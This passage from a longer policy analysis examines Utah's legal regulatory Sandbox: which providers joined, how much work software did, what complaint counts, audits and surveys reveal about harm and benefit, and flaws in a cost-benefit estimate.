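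**Superlegal/Lawgeex** reviews contracts. Ricca and Ambrose record that Lawgeex had permission to use software for legal advice and guided assistance. The company was still in the Sandbox in February 2026. Contract review is a useful test of whether software can apply legal judgment to a document, but its customers are mainly businesses, which can usually check the result or pay someone to do so. A regulator can therefore learn little from it about how a tenant facing eviction would cope with bad advice.

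**Rasa Legal** helps people clear their criminal records, and it best fits the court's original purpose. The task suits software because eligibility depends largely on fixed rules about the offense and the time that has passed. In February 2026, the reform committee listed Rasa among the participants that did not fit any of its four categories for future regulation. By late August, Rasa had voluntarily left the Sandbox. The working group gives no reason, but Rasa had little assurance about which rules would apply to it after the pilot ends in 2027.

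The list of three is probably incomplete for the whole period, because DeMeola also describes LawPal, a platform that generated documents for divorce, custody, eviction and debt cases. The working group may have counted only companies with a particular degree of automation, but it does not specify that degree.

### How much of the work software did

By January 2024, providers in the Sandbox had delivered 76,216 services. Moderate-innovation companies were a minority of the providers but accounted for 58% of the services. Their share had fallen during 2021 and then grown again:

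| Month | Services to date | Share from moderate-innovation providers | Share in the "nonlawyer" category |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 612 | 59% | 28% |
| December 2021 | 12,721 | 32% | 7% |
| July 2022 | 24,977 | 43% | 12% |
| December 2022 | 37,764 | 50% | 13% |
| January 2024 | 76,216 | 58% | 18% |

These are running totals, so they understate how fast the mix was changing. Of the services delivered after December 2022, moderate-innovation providers supplied about 65%, and roughly a quarter fell in the nonlawyer category. Law firms with unusual owners made up most of the authorized companies, but moderate-innovation providers delivered more of the services and deserved most of the regulator's attention.

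Lawyers appear to have done most of the work all the same. The office recorded 60,284 services in its "lawyer" category, or 79% of the total. (The lawyer and nonlawyer figures for that month add up to 2,000 less than the total. If the total is wrong, the lawyers' share was 81%.)

The category has a misleading name, however. A provider could report a service in one of two ways:

- The "lawyer" category covers work by a lawyer or a lawyer's employee, but also work by software that completes a form or document with some lawyer involvement.
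- The "nonlawyer" category covers every other service from a nonlawyer with lawyer involvement, whether the nonlawyer was a person or a program.

Each category therefore includes work by both people and software. If a program asked a woman about her marriage and produced her divorce papers under a lawyer's general supervision, the office would count that as a lawyer's service, just as if an attorney had argued a case in person. If a chatbot then told her whether to ask for custody, the office would put that advice in the same category as a health worker's help with a hospital bill. The 79% is an upper limit on what lawyers and their staff did themselves, and the real figure could be much lower.

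Together, the two sets of figures imply that at least 28,000 of the 43,900 services from moderate-innovation providers were in the lawyer category, even if those providers delivered every nonlawyer service. These 28,000 could have been ordinary legal work inside companies with a mixed staff, automated forms, or both. The published totals don't show which.

The office once had a separate figure for software. DeMeola reported in September 2021 that software, with lawyer involvement, had delivered over 550 services. Clients had sought a little over 3,000 services by then, so software may have handled about one in six. Later reports, as Cornett and Bednarz present them, have only the merged categories. Calculating an error rate for software requires a count of the services it delivered, so the lack of a separate figure seriously limits what anyone can learn about AI from Utah.

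Even the labels for service models are ambiguous. According to Austin Lawyer's *Bending the Rules*, the Utah office's category "software provider with lawyer involvement" consists mainly of technology companies that serve clients through lawyers they employ or hire on contract. Lawyers may therefore give all the advice at a company listed as a "software provider."

### Business, immigration and military matters

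The mix of legal areas changed more than the mix of providers. End-of-life planning, such as wills, was the largest area for most of the period from February 2021 to July 2022. Business matters became the largest in August 2022 and remained so in every later month with data. Military matters, which include veterans' benefits, first appeared in the published ranking in September 2022, in second place. Immigration rose to third in October 2022 and second in August 2023.

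Gradual client growth could hardly explain such a large one-month increase in military matters. A large new provider or a change in how the office sorted its data is more likely. Housing, which includes evictions, never ranked above fifth and dropped out of the ranking in September 2022. The reports listed only the top five to seven areas, so we can't tell how many housing services remained.

Critics in the bar thought the program had strayed from its purpose. In *The Sandbox*, a Utah Bar Journal article, Eisenberg (2022) wrote that the court and its planners had seen a gap in access to legal help mainly in consumer credit, family law and misdemeanor cases. He used the office's August 2022 report to show that these areas together made up only 7% of the matters Sandbox providers had handled. He also pointed out that many providers worked in personal injury, estate planning and business law,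 where lawyers were already plentiful, and that the court did not require applicants to serve people on low incomes.

Eisenberg is a trial lawyer who represents injured consumers and was leading a review of the Sandbox for the Utah Association of Justice. Some Sandbox companies competed in his field. That is a reason to check his argument, but the figure comes from the regulator's own data. He is right on the basic point that a program justified by the needs of people without lawyers was mostly doing something else.

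The 7% is still a narrow measure. It leaves out immigration, veterans' benefits and evictions, although Eisenberg himself includes evictions among the areas where most people have no lawyer. Drawing on the Stanford research, Legal Tech News' *5 Years Into Legal Regulatory Reforms in Arizona and Utah* (2025) reported that immigrants and veterans were among the groups that had benefited. The 7% would also include a wealthy couple's divorce but not a cheap will for someone who could never have paid a law firm.

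The number of people helped in these areas probably rose even as their share of services fell, because other work grew much faster. Family matters made up 15% of the services in DeMeola's 2021 figures, or about 450. A year later, the three areas together made up 7% of more than 27,000 services, or about 1,900. The most important number for access to justice is how many clients would otherwise have had no help, and a count of services by legal area doesn't measure this.

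The court in effect answered this criticism with its later rules, which made the program more focused. Reuters found that the dozen or so remaining participants used either technology to lower costs or nonlawyers to help with problems such as medical debt and domestic violence. But the court achieved this focus largely by removing providers, and it also limited for-profit immigration services, where many clients probably had few alternatives.

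Stanford's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* gives a more favorable account of who benefited, reporting that individual consumers, rather than corporate clients, were by far the main beneficiaries in both Utah and Arizona. Only Utah had nonprofit providers that focused on people with low incomes, and the researchers took this as support for waiving the ban on unauthorized practice of law (UPL) as well as the ownership rule. The finding about consumers seems to conflict with the large share of business services in Utah, but a business matter may be as small as one person registering a cleaning company. The researchers also appear to have classified providers by the clients they served, so a small nonprofit would count as much as a company with thousands of customers.

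One of the three researchers, Lucy Ricca, was the first executive director of the Innovation Office, so this assessment comes partly from an insider. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the Sandbox "has not attracted the kinds of technologies that perhaps regulators had hoped for". In their full report, Engstrom, Ricca and Knowlton (2025) also found that lawyers remained central to the services in both states.

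### Why no autonomous service opened

The working group on AI mainly blames timing, calling the Sandbox "ahead of its time". In August 2020 the public had no commercially significant generative language model, and legal software mostly assembled documents or managed workflows. The group thinks AI platforms only became good enough for complex legal tasks in 2025.

This account is convincing for the first two years but explains less about what came later. The office was supposed to resume processing applications after September 2024, and by February 2026 capable models had been available for some time, but the Sandbox still had no high-innovation provider. The later period is an imperfect test of the account, though, because the court had narrowed its admission rules and a newcomer could count on only two or three years before the pilot ended. Even in 2021, one company thought the older technology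 was good enough to apply with, and the court agreed to let it try.

Utah may also have been too small to attract some companies. About one in a hundred Americans lives there, and an authorization from its supreme court has no force in other states. Leaders of the Sandbox told Cornett and Bednarz that some interested companies had stayed away because they could have run their new model only in Utah. Other companies ran into conflicts with other states' rules. *Arizona and Utah lead the way on legal industry change* (2022), a Reuters column, reported that the big accounting firms had not applied in either state by October 2022, and that Stanford's researchers suggested the two markets might be too small for them.

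But companies do enter single states when the terms suit them. Arizona went from 19 approved businesses in 2022 to 136 in April 2025. It waives only the ownership rule, so those businesses still need lawyers for legal work. A small market is probably a bigger obstacle for a company that has to build and test a new product for one state's law than for a law firm that takes on an investor.

Delay and cost also discouraged some companies. In July 2023, Cornett and Bednarz surveyed 90 companies that were in the Sandbox, waiting to enter, or no longer involved. Of the 35 that answered, 24 had authorization. Respondents described long waits, unclear instructions, and doubts about whether they would ever get a permanent license. Some linked the cost of the delays to companies' decisions to withdraw. The official fees were modest, so the main expense was probably paying staff while the company could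 not sell its product.

These complaints are credible, but they do not explain why one kind of provider was missing. Low-innovation companies faced the same wait and kept applying, and nine more were authorized between July 2022 and February 2023. The single high-innovation company was authorized within the program's first year but did not open. The survey could not reach companies that had never applied, whose reasons matter most here.

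The option of working outside the Sandbox explains the pattern better. The Utah Supreme Court's original order required every provider within the program's scope to apply, expressly including nonlawyer-owned companies "practicing law through technology platforms". In practice, however, prosecutions for the unauthorized practice of law were rare. SixFifty, a legal technology company that applied early, now operates entirely outside the Sandbox and relies on disclaimers.

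A lawyer who shares fees with an investor without a waiver can lose a license and a career, while a software company has no license to lose. The reform committee wrote in February 2026 that lawyers who develop or deploy AI tools for legal needs face a significantly higher risk of regulatory action than nonlawyers do. So a law firm that wanted a nonlawyer owner had a strong reason to accept fees and reporting in return for a waiver. A chatbot company would have had to accept the program's most demanding supervision, including a compulsory audit, in return for protection in one state against a lawsuit it did not expect.

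This would produce roughly the mix that Utah got, with many unusual law firms, some companies that combined software with lawyers, and no service that worked without lawyers. This explanation is an inference, because the published research does not include interviews with the companies that stayed out. Most likely, technology was the main limit until about 2022, and after that the Sandbox offered software companies too little that they could not already get by releasing their products.

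### Learning from the providers that came

Utah has learned most about ownership, because it observed dozens of businesses with nonlawyer owners or unusual fee arrangements. Low-innovation providers alone delivered more than 32,000 services. Utah also gained some experience with trained nonlawyers and with lawyer-supervised software, but the merged categories make the two hard to separate.

The Sandbox has no service data on software that advises people without a lawyer. A good safety record among the other providers would not show that such software is safe, because the lawyer's checks may be what kept their services safe. Companies that volunteer for inspection are also likely to be more careful than those that avoid it. Good results from Utah's participants would therefore be weak evidence about the legal chatbots that people already use without any supervision.

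The working group had to look outside the Sandbox for most of its evidence on AI. It does not recommend keeping the program open just in case an autonomous service applies. If such a service seeks a license later, the group suggests that the court work with the state's separate AI office, which has technical staff.

The high-innovation company that withdrew never served a client, but its reason for leaving could still have helped the regulator. It might have failed to raise money, found that its software was not good enough, or decided that the audits cost more than the permission was worth. Each reason would call for a different change to the program. Neither Cornett and Bednarz nor the working group says why it withdrew.

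## What complaints, activity reports and audits show

By January 2024, Sandbox providers had delivered 76,216 services, and the Innovation Office knew of nine complaints that alleged one of the three harms it regulates. Independent lawyers had audited three providers and found no serious harm. According to IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, a summary of the institute's four reports, these results suggest the Sandbox is delivering services "safely at scale".

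The record shows that very few clients complained, but it is much weaker evidence of how many were harmed, because the regulator had little information besides complaints. In its February 2026 interim report, the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform described complaints and data tracking as the model's controls on harm once a provider was operating. The office also collected data on legal outcomes, but Cornett and Bednarz do not list outcomes among the contents of its monthly reports.

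### Checking the arithmetic

Cornett and Bednarz took their complaint figures from the office's activity report for January 2024. They count 14 complaints, nine of them harm-related, but give a rate of one complaint for every 4,011 services. These figures are inconsistent, since 14 complaints in 76,216 services is one in 5,444.

| Count | One complaint per | Share of services |
|---|---|---|
| 9 harm-related complaints | 8,468 services | 0.012% |
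| 14 complaints of any kind, the stated total | 5,444 services | 0.018% |
| 19 complaints of any kind, the total implied by the ratio | 4,011 services | 0.025% |

Dividing 76,216 by 19 gives 4,011 to the nearest whole number, so the office probably used a count of 19 to work out the ratio. Only the January 2024 report could show whether 14 or 19 is right, and the office has taken it down. The count of nine harm-related complaints is more reliable because it matches its own ratio exactly.

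Cornett and Bednarz also write that clients complained about less than 0.01% of services, but all three rates in the table are higher. The mistake probably comes from older figures that gave a separate percentage for each type of harm. In October 2022, the Office of Legal Services Innovation (2022) put two of the three types below 0.01% and the third at about 0.01%. Each percentage was correct, but the total was about 0.02%. The error makes little practical difference, since 0.012% is also tiny, but IAALS repeats it in its summary, where more people will read it.

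Two other sets of figures do not add up:

- For January 2024, the services in the lawyer and nonlawyer categories come to 74,216, which is 2,000 short of the total. The figures by innovation level do add up to 76,216, and so do the complaint ratios, so the mistake is probably in one of the two categories. Cornett and Bednarz put the nonlawyer share at 21% in their text. That would fit 15,932 services better than the 13,932 they print.
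- For July 2023, the figures by innovation level come to 63,572, or 2,774 more than the stated total of 60,798. Here the lawyer and nonlawyer categories match the total.

The evaluation's figures can be checked directly for one month, December 2021, because IAALS still hosts the Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Innovation Office Activity Report* (2022) for that month. The service totals match, but some other figures differ. The activity report lists 54 applications received by then and 18 providers authorized in the two lowest tiers, while the evaluation lists 59 and 17.

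A larger difference is in the kinds of legal work. In the office's own report, military matters and veterans' benefits were the largest area, with 43% of all services, but the evaluators' ranking for that month omits them. Eisenberg, who worked from the office's August 2022 report, also named military matters among the main areas. Military matters were therefore already the Sandbox's largest area at least nine months before September 2022, when they suddenly appear in the ranking. No new provider or change of categories is needed to explain that appearance.

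Only three of the providers open in December 2021 had permission to handle military matters, so at most three companies supplied the military services that made up more than two fifths of all the services the Sandbox had delivered. The complaint rate for the whole program therefore mainly reflects its busiest providers. If a small provider had given bad advice to all of its 50 clients and three of them had complained, the overall rate in January 2024 would still have been about one harm-related complaint in 6,350 services.

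The count of services is also ambiguous, because in December 2021 the office described the same 12,721 services as "sought" in one line and treated them as "delivered" when it calculated the complaint rate. Some may have been unfinished matters, whose clients did not yet know the result. There were also fewer clients than services, about 10,000, because some clients used more than one. If the ratio of clients to services stayed about the same, the nine complaints of January 2024 came from a pool of roughly 60,000 clients, or about one complaint per 6,500 clients.

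### What clients complained about

The office published the type of harm for six of the nine complaints, all received by the end of September 2022. Three clients complained that they failed to use a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, two that they got an inaccurate or inappropriate result, and one that they bought a service they did not need. The other three complaints arrived between October 2022 and January 2024.

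None of these sources describes the cases, so a lost right could mean that a client lost a home after missing a deadline or that someone waited too long to dispute a small bill. In December 2021, the office wrote that providers had responded adequately to the four harm-related complaints it had received by then, but did not explain what the providers had done. It is also unclear whether any of the nine clients was right, because a complaint is only an allegation and a client who lost a hopeless case may blame the adviser.

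There were either five or ten complaints outside the three categories, and they are just as unclear. They would presumably include a complaint from a client who paid far too much for good advice, since overpayment is not a regulated harm in Utah.

Harm-related complaints became rarer as the program grew:

| Period ending | Services to date | Harm-related complaints to date | One complaint per |
|---|---|---|---|
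| July 2021 | just over 3,000 | 2 | 1,500 services |
| December 2021 | 12,721 | 4 | 3,180 services |
| September 2022 | about 29,000 | 6 | 4,800 services |
| January 2024 | 76,216 | 9 | 8,468 services |

The last three complaints came during a period with about 47,000 services. That is roughly one complaint per 16,000 services, a tenth of the first-year rate. Providers may have become more careful, or the newer services may have been simpler. Chance could also explain part of the fall, because there were so few complaints.

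A program's complaint rate will fall as the program grows, even if its services are no safer, because some harm takes time to appear. Half of the 76,216 services dated from after December 2022, so those clients had about a year at most to discover a problem. Wills and other end-of-life planning were a substantial part of the early work, and a family may not find a mistake in a will until the client has died.

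### How many harmed clients nine complaints could represent

Supporters of the Sandbox drew firm conclusions early. In September 2021, when the Office of Legal Services Innovation had two harm-related complaints from about 3,000 services, DeMeola wrote that the data had proved fears of harm to consumers unfounded. Stanford's researchers were more careful a year later. According to the Office's summary of their view, the reforms did not so far appear to pose a substantial risk to consumers.

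The true rate of harm could be higher than the complaint rate for two reasons. The first is chance. Another 76,216 services just like these might have led to six complaints or 14. At the 95% confidence level, nine complaints are compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 17.1 in 76,216, or one in 4,460 services. That is still low, so chance alone cannot be concealing much harm.

The second reason is that many harmed clients do not complain, and this could hide a great deal. If one harmed client in 100 complains, then nine complaints stand for 900 harmed clients, or 1.2% of services. The result depends almost entirely on that assumption:

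| Share of harmed clients who complain | Harmed clients behind nine complaints | Share of services | Share of services at the upper limit of 17.1 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 0.012% | 0.022% |
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 12% | 22% |

Nobody has measured the share for the Sandbox. The best clue is in the Office of Legal Services Innovation's own December 2021 report, which said that experts who review lawyers' work typically find errors in a fifth to a quarter of cases. The report did not name the studies behind this figure.

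Lawyers and their staff did much of the Sandbox's work, so ordinary lawyers' error rate is a reasonable basis for an estimate. At about that rate, between 15,000 and 19,000 of the 76,216 services would have contained an error, with one harm-related complaint for every 1,700 to 2,100 of those services. Many errors do no damage. If only one in 20 did, which is a guess, roughly 760 to 950 clients would have been harmed, and about one in 100 of them would have complained. For the complaint count to be close to the real amount of harm, either the providers must have been far more accurate than ordinary lawyers or nearly all their mistakes must have been harmless.

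People go to a legal adviser because they don't know the law, so a harmed client may not realize she has anything to complain about. A tenant who loses a case, for example, may never learn that she had a good defense. A second lawyer could tell her, but many of these clients did not have one nearby. By October 2022, Sandbox providers had delivered services in 15 of Utah's 17 "legal deserts", counties with less than one lawyer per 1,000 residents. The office presented this as a success in reaching people, and it may well have been, although a single service was enough for a county to count. But mistakes are also less likely to come to light where lawyers are scarce.

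A client who does suspect a mistake gains little by reporting it. The Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* says that the regulator will not give legal advice or help to resolve the complaint, and that it may share the information with the company. A client who wants her money back or her case reopened has to seek that elsewhere. The form is also only for people who received a service, which excludes others the service may harm, such as a landlord who faces a baseless claim drafted by a chatbot or a child whose parents signed a bad custody agreement.

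The client must also know that the regulator exists. Superlegal, the contract-review company, tells people in a sign-up notice that it is part of a Utah pilot that allows the practice of law through technology, possibly including AI. The notice links to a page for sending feedback to the court's innovation committee. It is clearer than most legal disclosures, but people see it before anything has gone wrong, and it invites "feedback" rather than complaints.

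Many complaints also reached the office through the company concerned. In December 2021 the office wrote that providers had reported all seven complaints received by then. Clients could write to the regulator directly, but apparently nobody had, or the office did not count those complaints separately. A company has good reason to settle a client's complaint quietly and treat it as customer service. The reporting requirement counters this only if the office can check, and with two employees it could not check much.

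Utah's consumer privacy law took effect at the end of 2023 and had drawn 32 complaints after about eighteen months. The Utah Attorney General reported that the lack of complaints had limited enforcement. Most people cannot see what a company does with their data, just as most clients cannot judge a legal argument. The Attorney General treated the low number as an obstacle to finding violations, whereas IAALS took a similar number as a sign of safety.

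The Utah Supreme Court accepted part of this criticism and began requiring client surveys in March 2023, after some of those it consulted called complaints too passive a way to learn about clients' experiences. Surveys reach clients who would not have complained, but clients can still report only the mistakes they know about.

### A warning level that complaints could not reach

The court's order and the office's manuals contain no number for an acceptable level of harm, but the December 2021 activity report does. At least for a time, then, the office had the kind of numerical threshold that the court had asked for. The Office of Legal Services Innovation sorted providers by the share of their customers who made harm-related complaints:

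- At 10% or less, it considered the risk reasonable and took no further step.
- At 11% to 25%, it would watch the provider and probably ask for more information.
- Above 25%, the provider would have to work with the office on a plan to improve quality, and the office might recommend that the court suspend it.

The office based these limits on the studies in which experts found errors in a fifth to a quarter of lawyers' cases. It was sensible to hold new providers to roughly the standard that lawyers actually meet, but the figures are not comparable. Experts in the studies found errors by reading files, whereas the office counted complaints from clients, who miss most errors.

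If one harmed client in ten complains, which is probably optimistic, a provider that harmed every client would get complaints from 10% of them, and the office would still class its risk as reasonable. In December 2021, the whole Sandbox had four harm-related complaints from about 10,000 clients, or 0.04%. Under this scheme, complaints could have become 250 times as common without requiring further assessment.

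The office said the scheme suited the "early stages" of the program. As services grew, it planned to add legal outcomes, financial outcomes and expert audits for the riskier providers, and to judge harm on all of these together, which would have been much better. Two years later, the public evidence on quality still consisted of complaints and three audits.

The limits would have made sense for audits. If two lawyers read a provider's files and found errors in more than a quarter of them, the provider would be doing worse than the lawyers in the studies, and the regulator would have good reason to step in.

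### Three audits

Cornett and Bednarz report that the three audits found no evidence of "material or substantial harm to consumers" and rated the services at least satisfactory. All three providers were at the moderate level. The audits are the best direct evidence of quality the Sandbox produced, but they cover very little of the work.

The audits seem to be old. By December 2021 the office had collected files from three moderate-level providers and reviewed two sets. By August 2022, according to Eisenberg, it had completed three audits and begun a fourth. In January 2024 the total was still three, and nothing in the published record explains what happened to the fourth. If these are the same three audits, as seems likely, all of the files date from before 2022. Moderate-level providers had delivered 4,040 services by then, compared with 43,900 by January 2024, so the files would have come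 from about the first tenth of the work at that level.

In October 2022, the Office of Legal Services Innovation told Utah's Judicial Council that it had done fewer audits than projected because providers had not yet completed enough services. That explanation was plausible for new entrants, but it is less convincing for the next fifteen months, when the number of moderate-level services roughly tripled. The court later suspended audits altogether until September 2024.

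Under the current rules, the court decides whether a moderate-level provider needs an audit. IAALS gives consumer complaints as an example of what might prompt one. If clients don't notice that a service is bad, they don't complain, and the court may have no reason to order the audit that would reveal the problem. Low-level providers, which delivered 42% of the services, face no audits.

The small number of files also limits the conclusion. The current procedure calls for 20 files from each provider, and if the early audits used the same number, the auditors read 60 files. If 60 randomly chosen files contain no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at the 95% confidence level. Across all 43,900 moderate-level services, that would be more than 2,000 cases of serious harm. The audits do not suggest harm on that scale, but they cannot rule it out.

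Even that limit holds only if the files are chosen at random, and in Utah the provider gathers them itself. A company that made serious mistakes in a quarter of its cases could easily find 20 good ones. Providers already send the office a record of every service, so with little extra work it could pick 20 entries at random and ask for those files.

Eisenberg objected in late 2022 that neither the court nor the office had released information that would let the bar or the public judge how rigorous the audits were. IAALS has since published an outline of the procedure, which answers part of the objection. The published accounts still omit the names of the audited companies, the number of files, the questions the auditors answered and, most unfortunately, the number of errors they found. The office's own baseline implies that 60 files from ordinary lawyers would contain 12 to 15 errors, so an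 error count for the Sandbox files would have allowed at least a rough comparison between the new providers and lawyers, which the description "at least satisfactory" does not.

Complaints and audits cannot show how large the risk was at the high level, because the only provider there withdrew without ever opening. The Office of Legal Services Innovation identified it in December 2021 as AAA Fair Credit, which planned to give advice on financial problems, healthcare and public benefits. The office listed its model as a nonlawyer provider without lawyer involvement, a separate category from software. Its withdrawal is therefore not evidence of whether software was ready to work without a lawyer, and there is no sign that Utah ever authorized a software provider to do so.

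Some people in the Sandbox may have advised clients without a lawyer. The Timpanogos Legal Center's advocates, whose service opened in June 2021, deal with domestic violence and family matters. The office placed them at the moderate level, although it described their model in the same way as AAA Fair Credit's. Their results would help show how much a lawyer's supervision adds, but the published reports do not give separate figures for them.

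The same is true of software that lawyers supervised. The office did not publish complaints by provider or by type of service, so it is impossible to tell whether any of the nine involved software. If software handled one service in six, as it may have in 2021, and drew complaints at the average rate, it would have accounted for one or two of the nine. Even a complete breakdown would have given numbers too small to show whether software was safer or more dangerous than people.

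### No comparable record for lawyers

The fairest defense of the Sandbox is that regulators know even less about ordinary lawyers. Nobody in Utah counts how many wills, divorces or contracts law firms handle each year, so nobody can calculate their complaint rate. Law firms do not send a regulator monthly records of their clients' results or have outside lawyers read 20 of their files. Cornett and Bednarz point out that equivalent data on traditional legal services is not systematically tracked or open to researchers.

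If nine complaints are meaningless as evidence about safety, so is a lawyer's clean disciplinary record, because clients of law firms also fail to notice mistakes. The studies the office cited suggest that lawyers make many of them. It would be unreasonable to close the Sandbox because its safety is unproven while assuming, on less evidence, that law firms are safe.

But the lack of a baseline also rules out the claim that Sandbox providers are as safe as lawyers. The court asked its regulator to judge risk against the legal help that people can already get, and the data do not allow that comparison. The AI working group of the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform explained why in its August 2026 draft. Sandbox complaints went to a hotline and concerned a few companies, while the data on lawyers consist of bar complaints, disciplinary cases and malpractice suits that involve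 thousands of practitioners and are not collected centrally.

The group concluded that "it is not possible to glean much from an absence of data". It agreed that there were very few complaints, but warned against judging the Sandbox on data alone. It advised other states to design their data systems before opening a sandbox, with help from academics or other experts.

Its caution is better founded than IAALS's phrase "safely at scale". The full evaluation is also more careful than the summary. In it, Cornett and Bednarz call the data on quality extremely limited and see much room to improve how the office collects it. The record supports the fairly modest conclusion that sandbox services did not cause widespread, obvious harm that clients recognized and reported. This is somewhat reassuring about services in which a lawyer did or supervised the work, because a serious and common problem would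 probably have produced more than nine complaints in over three years. The record does not show whether serious mistakes affected one client in 5,000 or one in 50.

The office could have gathered much better evidence. It could have had lawyers review 300 files drawn at random from all providers, mixed with 300 similar files from volunteer law firms, without telling the reviewers which were which. At the audit price of $2,000 for 20 files, the 600 reviews would have cost about $60,000, less than a sixth of the office's annual running costs. If lawyers made errors in 20% of their files and Sandbox providers in 35%, a study of that size would almost certainly have detected the difference. It would have provided the baseline the Sandbox lacked, though it could not have measured rare disasters.

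### The shrinking public record

At first the office published a lot. Its December 2021 report runs to 16 pages and lists every provider by name, with its risk level, business model, legal areas and launch date. It also gives the month and type of each harm-related complaint. Few regulators of any profession publish this much about a program little more than a year old. But the report does not show how many services or complaints each provider had, so readers cannot compare companies.

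The reports contained less about each company as the number of providers grew. The office published one for nearly every month until January 2024 and then stopped. In early 2025 it replaced the old reports on its website with a single table of some of the same figures and announced there that future reports would be annual. The office later resumed posting monthly figures, which Cornett and Bednarz describe as limited, but it has not restored the old reports.

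The office gave no reason for removing the reports. Cornett and Bednarz suggest that detailed monthly updates had become hard to sustain without more resources. This would explain why a very small staff stopped writing new reports, but not why the office removed the old ones, which cost almost nothing to keep online.

The loss was worse because the office published no monthly figures and conducted no audits between January and September 2024, so outsiders had no new evidence about quality while providers went on serving clients. Most of the complaint record now survives only in the evaluators' copy of the monthly figures, which contains errors that other researchers can no longer correct from the originals. The court's working group on AI relied on IAALS's research when it reviewed the Sandbox's harm record in August 2026, and the complaint figures in that research end in January 2024.

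## What surveys, an economic estimate and controlled experiments say about benefit

Even a perfect count of harmed clients would not show whether the Sandbox helped anyone, because a service can be harmless but useless, or can harm a few clients and still leave most of them much better off.

In *The Future of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, the March 2023 letter that changed the program's rules, the justices of the Utah Supreme Court wrote that they had "very little data on whether and how these reforms may be benefitting consumers". They listed what would count as a benefit: more access to advice or services, lower cost, more information, greater knowledge, and better control and choice.

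By October 2022, the Office of Legal Services Innovation had recorded services in 27 of Utah's 29 counties and in more than 150 cities and towns. These records show where clients lived, but not whether they got a better result than they would have elsewhere.

### What companies and leaders reported

In their July 2023 survey, Cornett and Bednarz asked companies to list up to seven goals for joining the Sandbox and to rate how far they had achieved each one. Companies rated 76% of the goals as achieved at least as well as they expected, and 45% as better than expected. IAALS takes the 76% as a sign of "real progress".

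The percentage covers only 102 of the 156 goals the companies had listed, so more than a third have no rating. Many of the missing ratings probably come from the 11 of 35 respondents that had no current authorization, since a company still waiting to open has little to rate. If every unrated goal had failed, the share achieved would be about 50%. The response rate was also only 39%, and only three respondents had withdrawn. A company whose plans had collapsed had little reason to fill in the form.

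A larger problem is that the companies chose the goals and judged their progress against their own expectations. One company's goal was to start a successful marketing strategy for its personal injury services. The evaluators classify such goals as growth, which they match with the court's aim of a competitive legal market. The company could fully achieve this goal even if its clients did no better than with the lawyers they would otherwise have hired.

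The survey is fair evidence of how the program worked for companies, much like the British financial regulator's early results, because companies know whether they found customers, what the delays cost them and whether they want to stay. But a company rarely knows how its clients would have fared without it, so the survey is poor evidence about clients.

Cornett and Bednarz interviewed six leaders from the court, the bar, the Innovation Office and its committee in September 2023 and October 2024. The leaders thought the services were reaching people who could not otherwise have got legal help, and that individuals and small businesses were benefiting from nonlawyer providers. Their criticisms of their own program are more convincing. They said it had over-regulated low-risk companies and could not depend on volunteers for long, and some worried that state supreme courts have no training as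 regulators. One called a basis in data a "drop-dead feature" of any sandbox, but the leaders also described trouble working out which data would show whether this one was effective.

### The client survey

In March 2023, the Utah Supreme Court ordered a client survey that was supposed to gather clients' own views through a rating and one open question. The court kept the survey short because more people answer short surveys. The answers were to go straight to the court's data analyst, and the justices promised to publish the combined results in the monthly public report.

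The evaluation contains no results from this survey. Cornett and Bednarz list the figures they took from the monthly reports, and client scores are not among them. The reports ended in January 2024, less than a year after the court's letter. It is unclear how many companies ever sent the survey, because the office's February 2024 manual still did not mention the recommendation score. The Utah State Bar's *Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation Customer Feedback Form* now invites comments from clients of seven named providers. According to the form, the bar may publish summaries of the answers, but none appear on the page.

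Published scores would have helped measure some of the benefits on the court's list, since clients can judge whether a service was cheap, clear and easy to reach. But clients might have scored more generously because the email begins by telling them that a court project to increase the availability of legal services made their service possible.

The survey also left out the most important question for measuring benefit, which was what respondents would have done without the service. People guess badly about this, but their answers would still have been better than the national average that the evaluators had to use in their economic estimate.

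### Costs and benefits in dollars

In May 2026, Cornett and Bednarz published an analysis of the Sandbox's social return on investment, which is the monetary value of a program's effects divided by the value of the resources put into it. For August 2020 to July 2023, they estimated that the Sandbox produced $1.17 to $1.71 in value for every dollar of resources.

They counted these costs:

| Cost | How they valued it | Low | High |
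|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation Office | $384,000 a year | $1,121,000 | $1,121,000 |
| Five justices | 2% to 5% of their working time | $65,000 | $164,000 |
| Court staff | 5% to 10% of one employee's time | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Five committee volunteers | 5% to 10% of their time, at a lawyer's salary | $75,000 | $229,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,270,000** | **$1,534,000** |

Counting unpaid and salaried time makes the estimate more complete than a list of bills. The largest item is less reliable, because the evaluators applied the annual running cost that the court reported in March 2023 to the whole period. The court had said in the same letter that the first two years included start-up work such as building a database.

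The economic estimate leaves out what companies spent to develop and launch their services, although the researchers had asked about this in their 2023 survey. They explain that they wanted to judge the court's investment, not the companies' business models. That suits a court deciding how to use its budget, but the result is not a full account of what society spent and gained.

On the other side are three benefits:

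| Benefit | How they valued it | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court time | 0.2% to 0.6% of the pay of judges, staff and court lawyers | $204,000 | $682,000 |
| Lower legal fees | 10,944 to 12,160 services, at $88 to $98 each | $963,000 | $1,192,000 |
| Lower indirect costs | 6,912 to 8,069 clients, at $46 to $92 each | $318,000 | $742,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,485,000** | **$2,616,000** |

**Court time.** People without lawyers take up a lot of judges' and clerks' time, so help from a Sandbox provider might relieve the courts. Cornett and Bednarz assume that each of 24,000 clients had one legal issue, that 38% to 49% of the issues involved a court, and that 80% to 82% of the clients would have represented themselves. That leaves 7,296 to 9,643 issues, or 1.7% to 2.9% of the civil and family cases filed in Utah during the period. They then estimate the share of court time such cases take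 up and the cost of that time.

The result is the cost of all the time that courts spend on such cases. The evaluators state that this step "does not estimate actual cost savings to the courts", but they add the whole amount to the benefits. That would be correct only if a case with Sandbox help needed no court time, but a divorce still needs a judge when a software company has prepared the papers. Without this amount, the return falls to between $1.01 and $1.26.

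The share of issues that involve a court also looks too high. The Utah Supreme Court reported that, by March 2023, 40% of services were for small businesses, 21% concerned military benefits and 13% immigration. Federal agencies and courts handle immigration and veterans' benefits, so help with those matters saves Utah's courts nothing.

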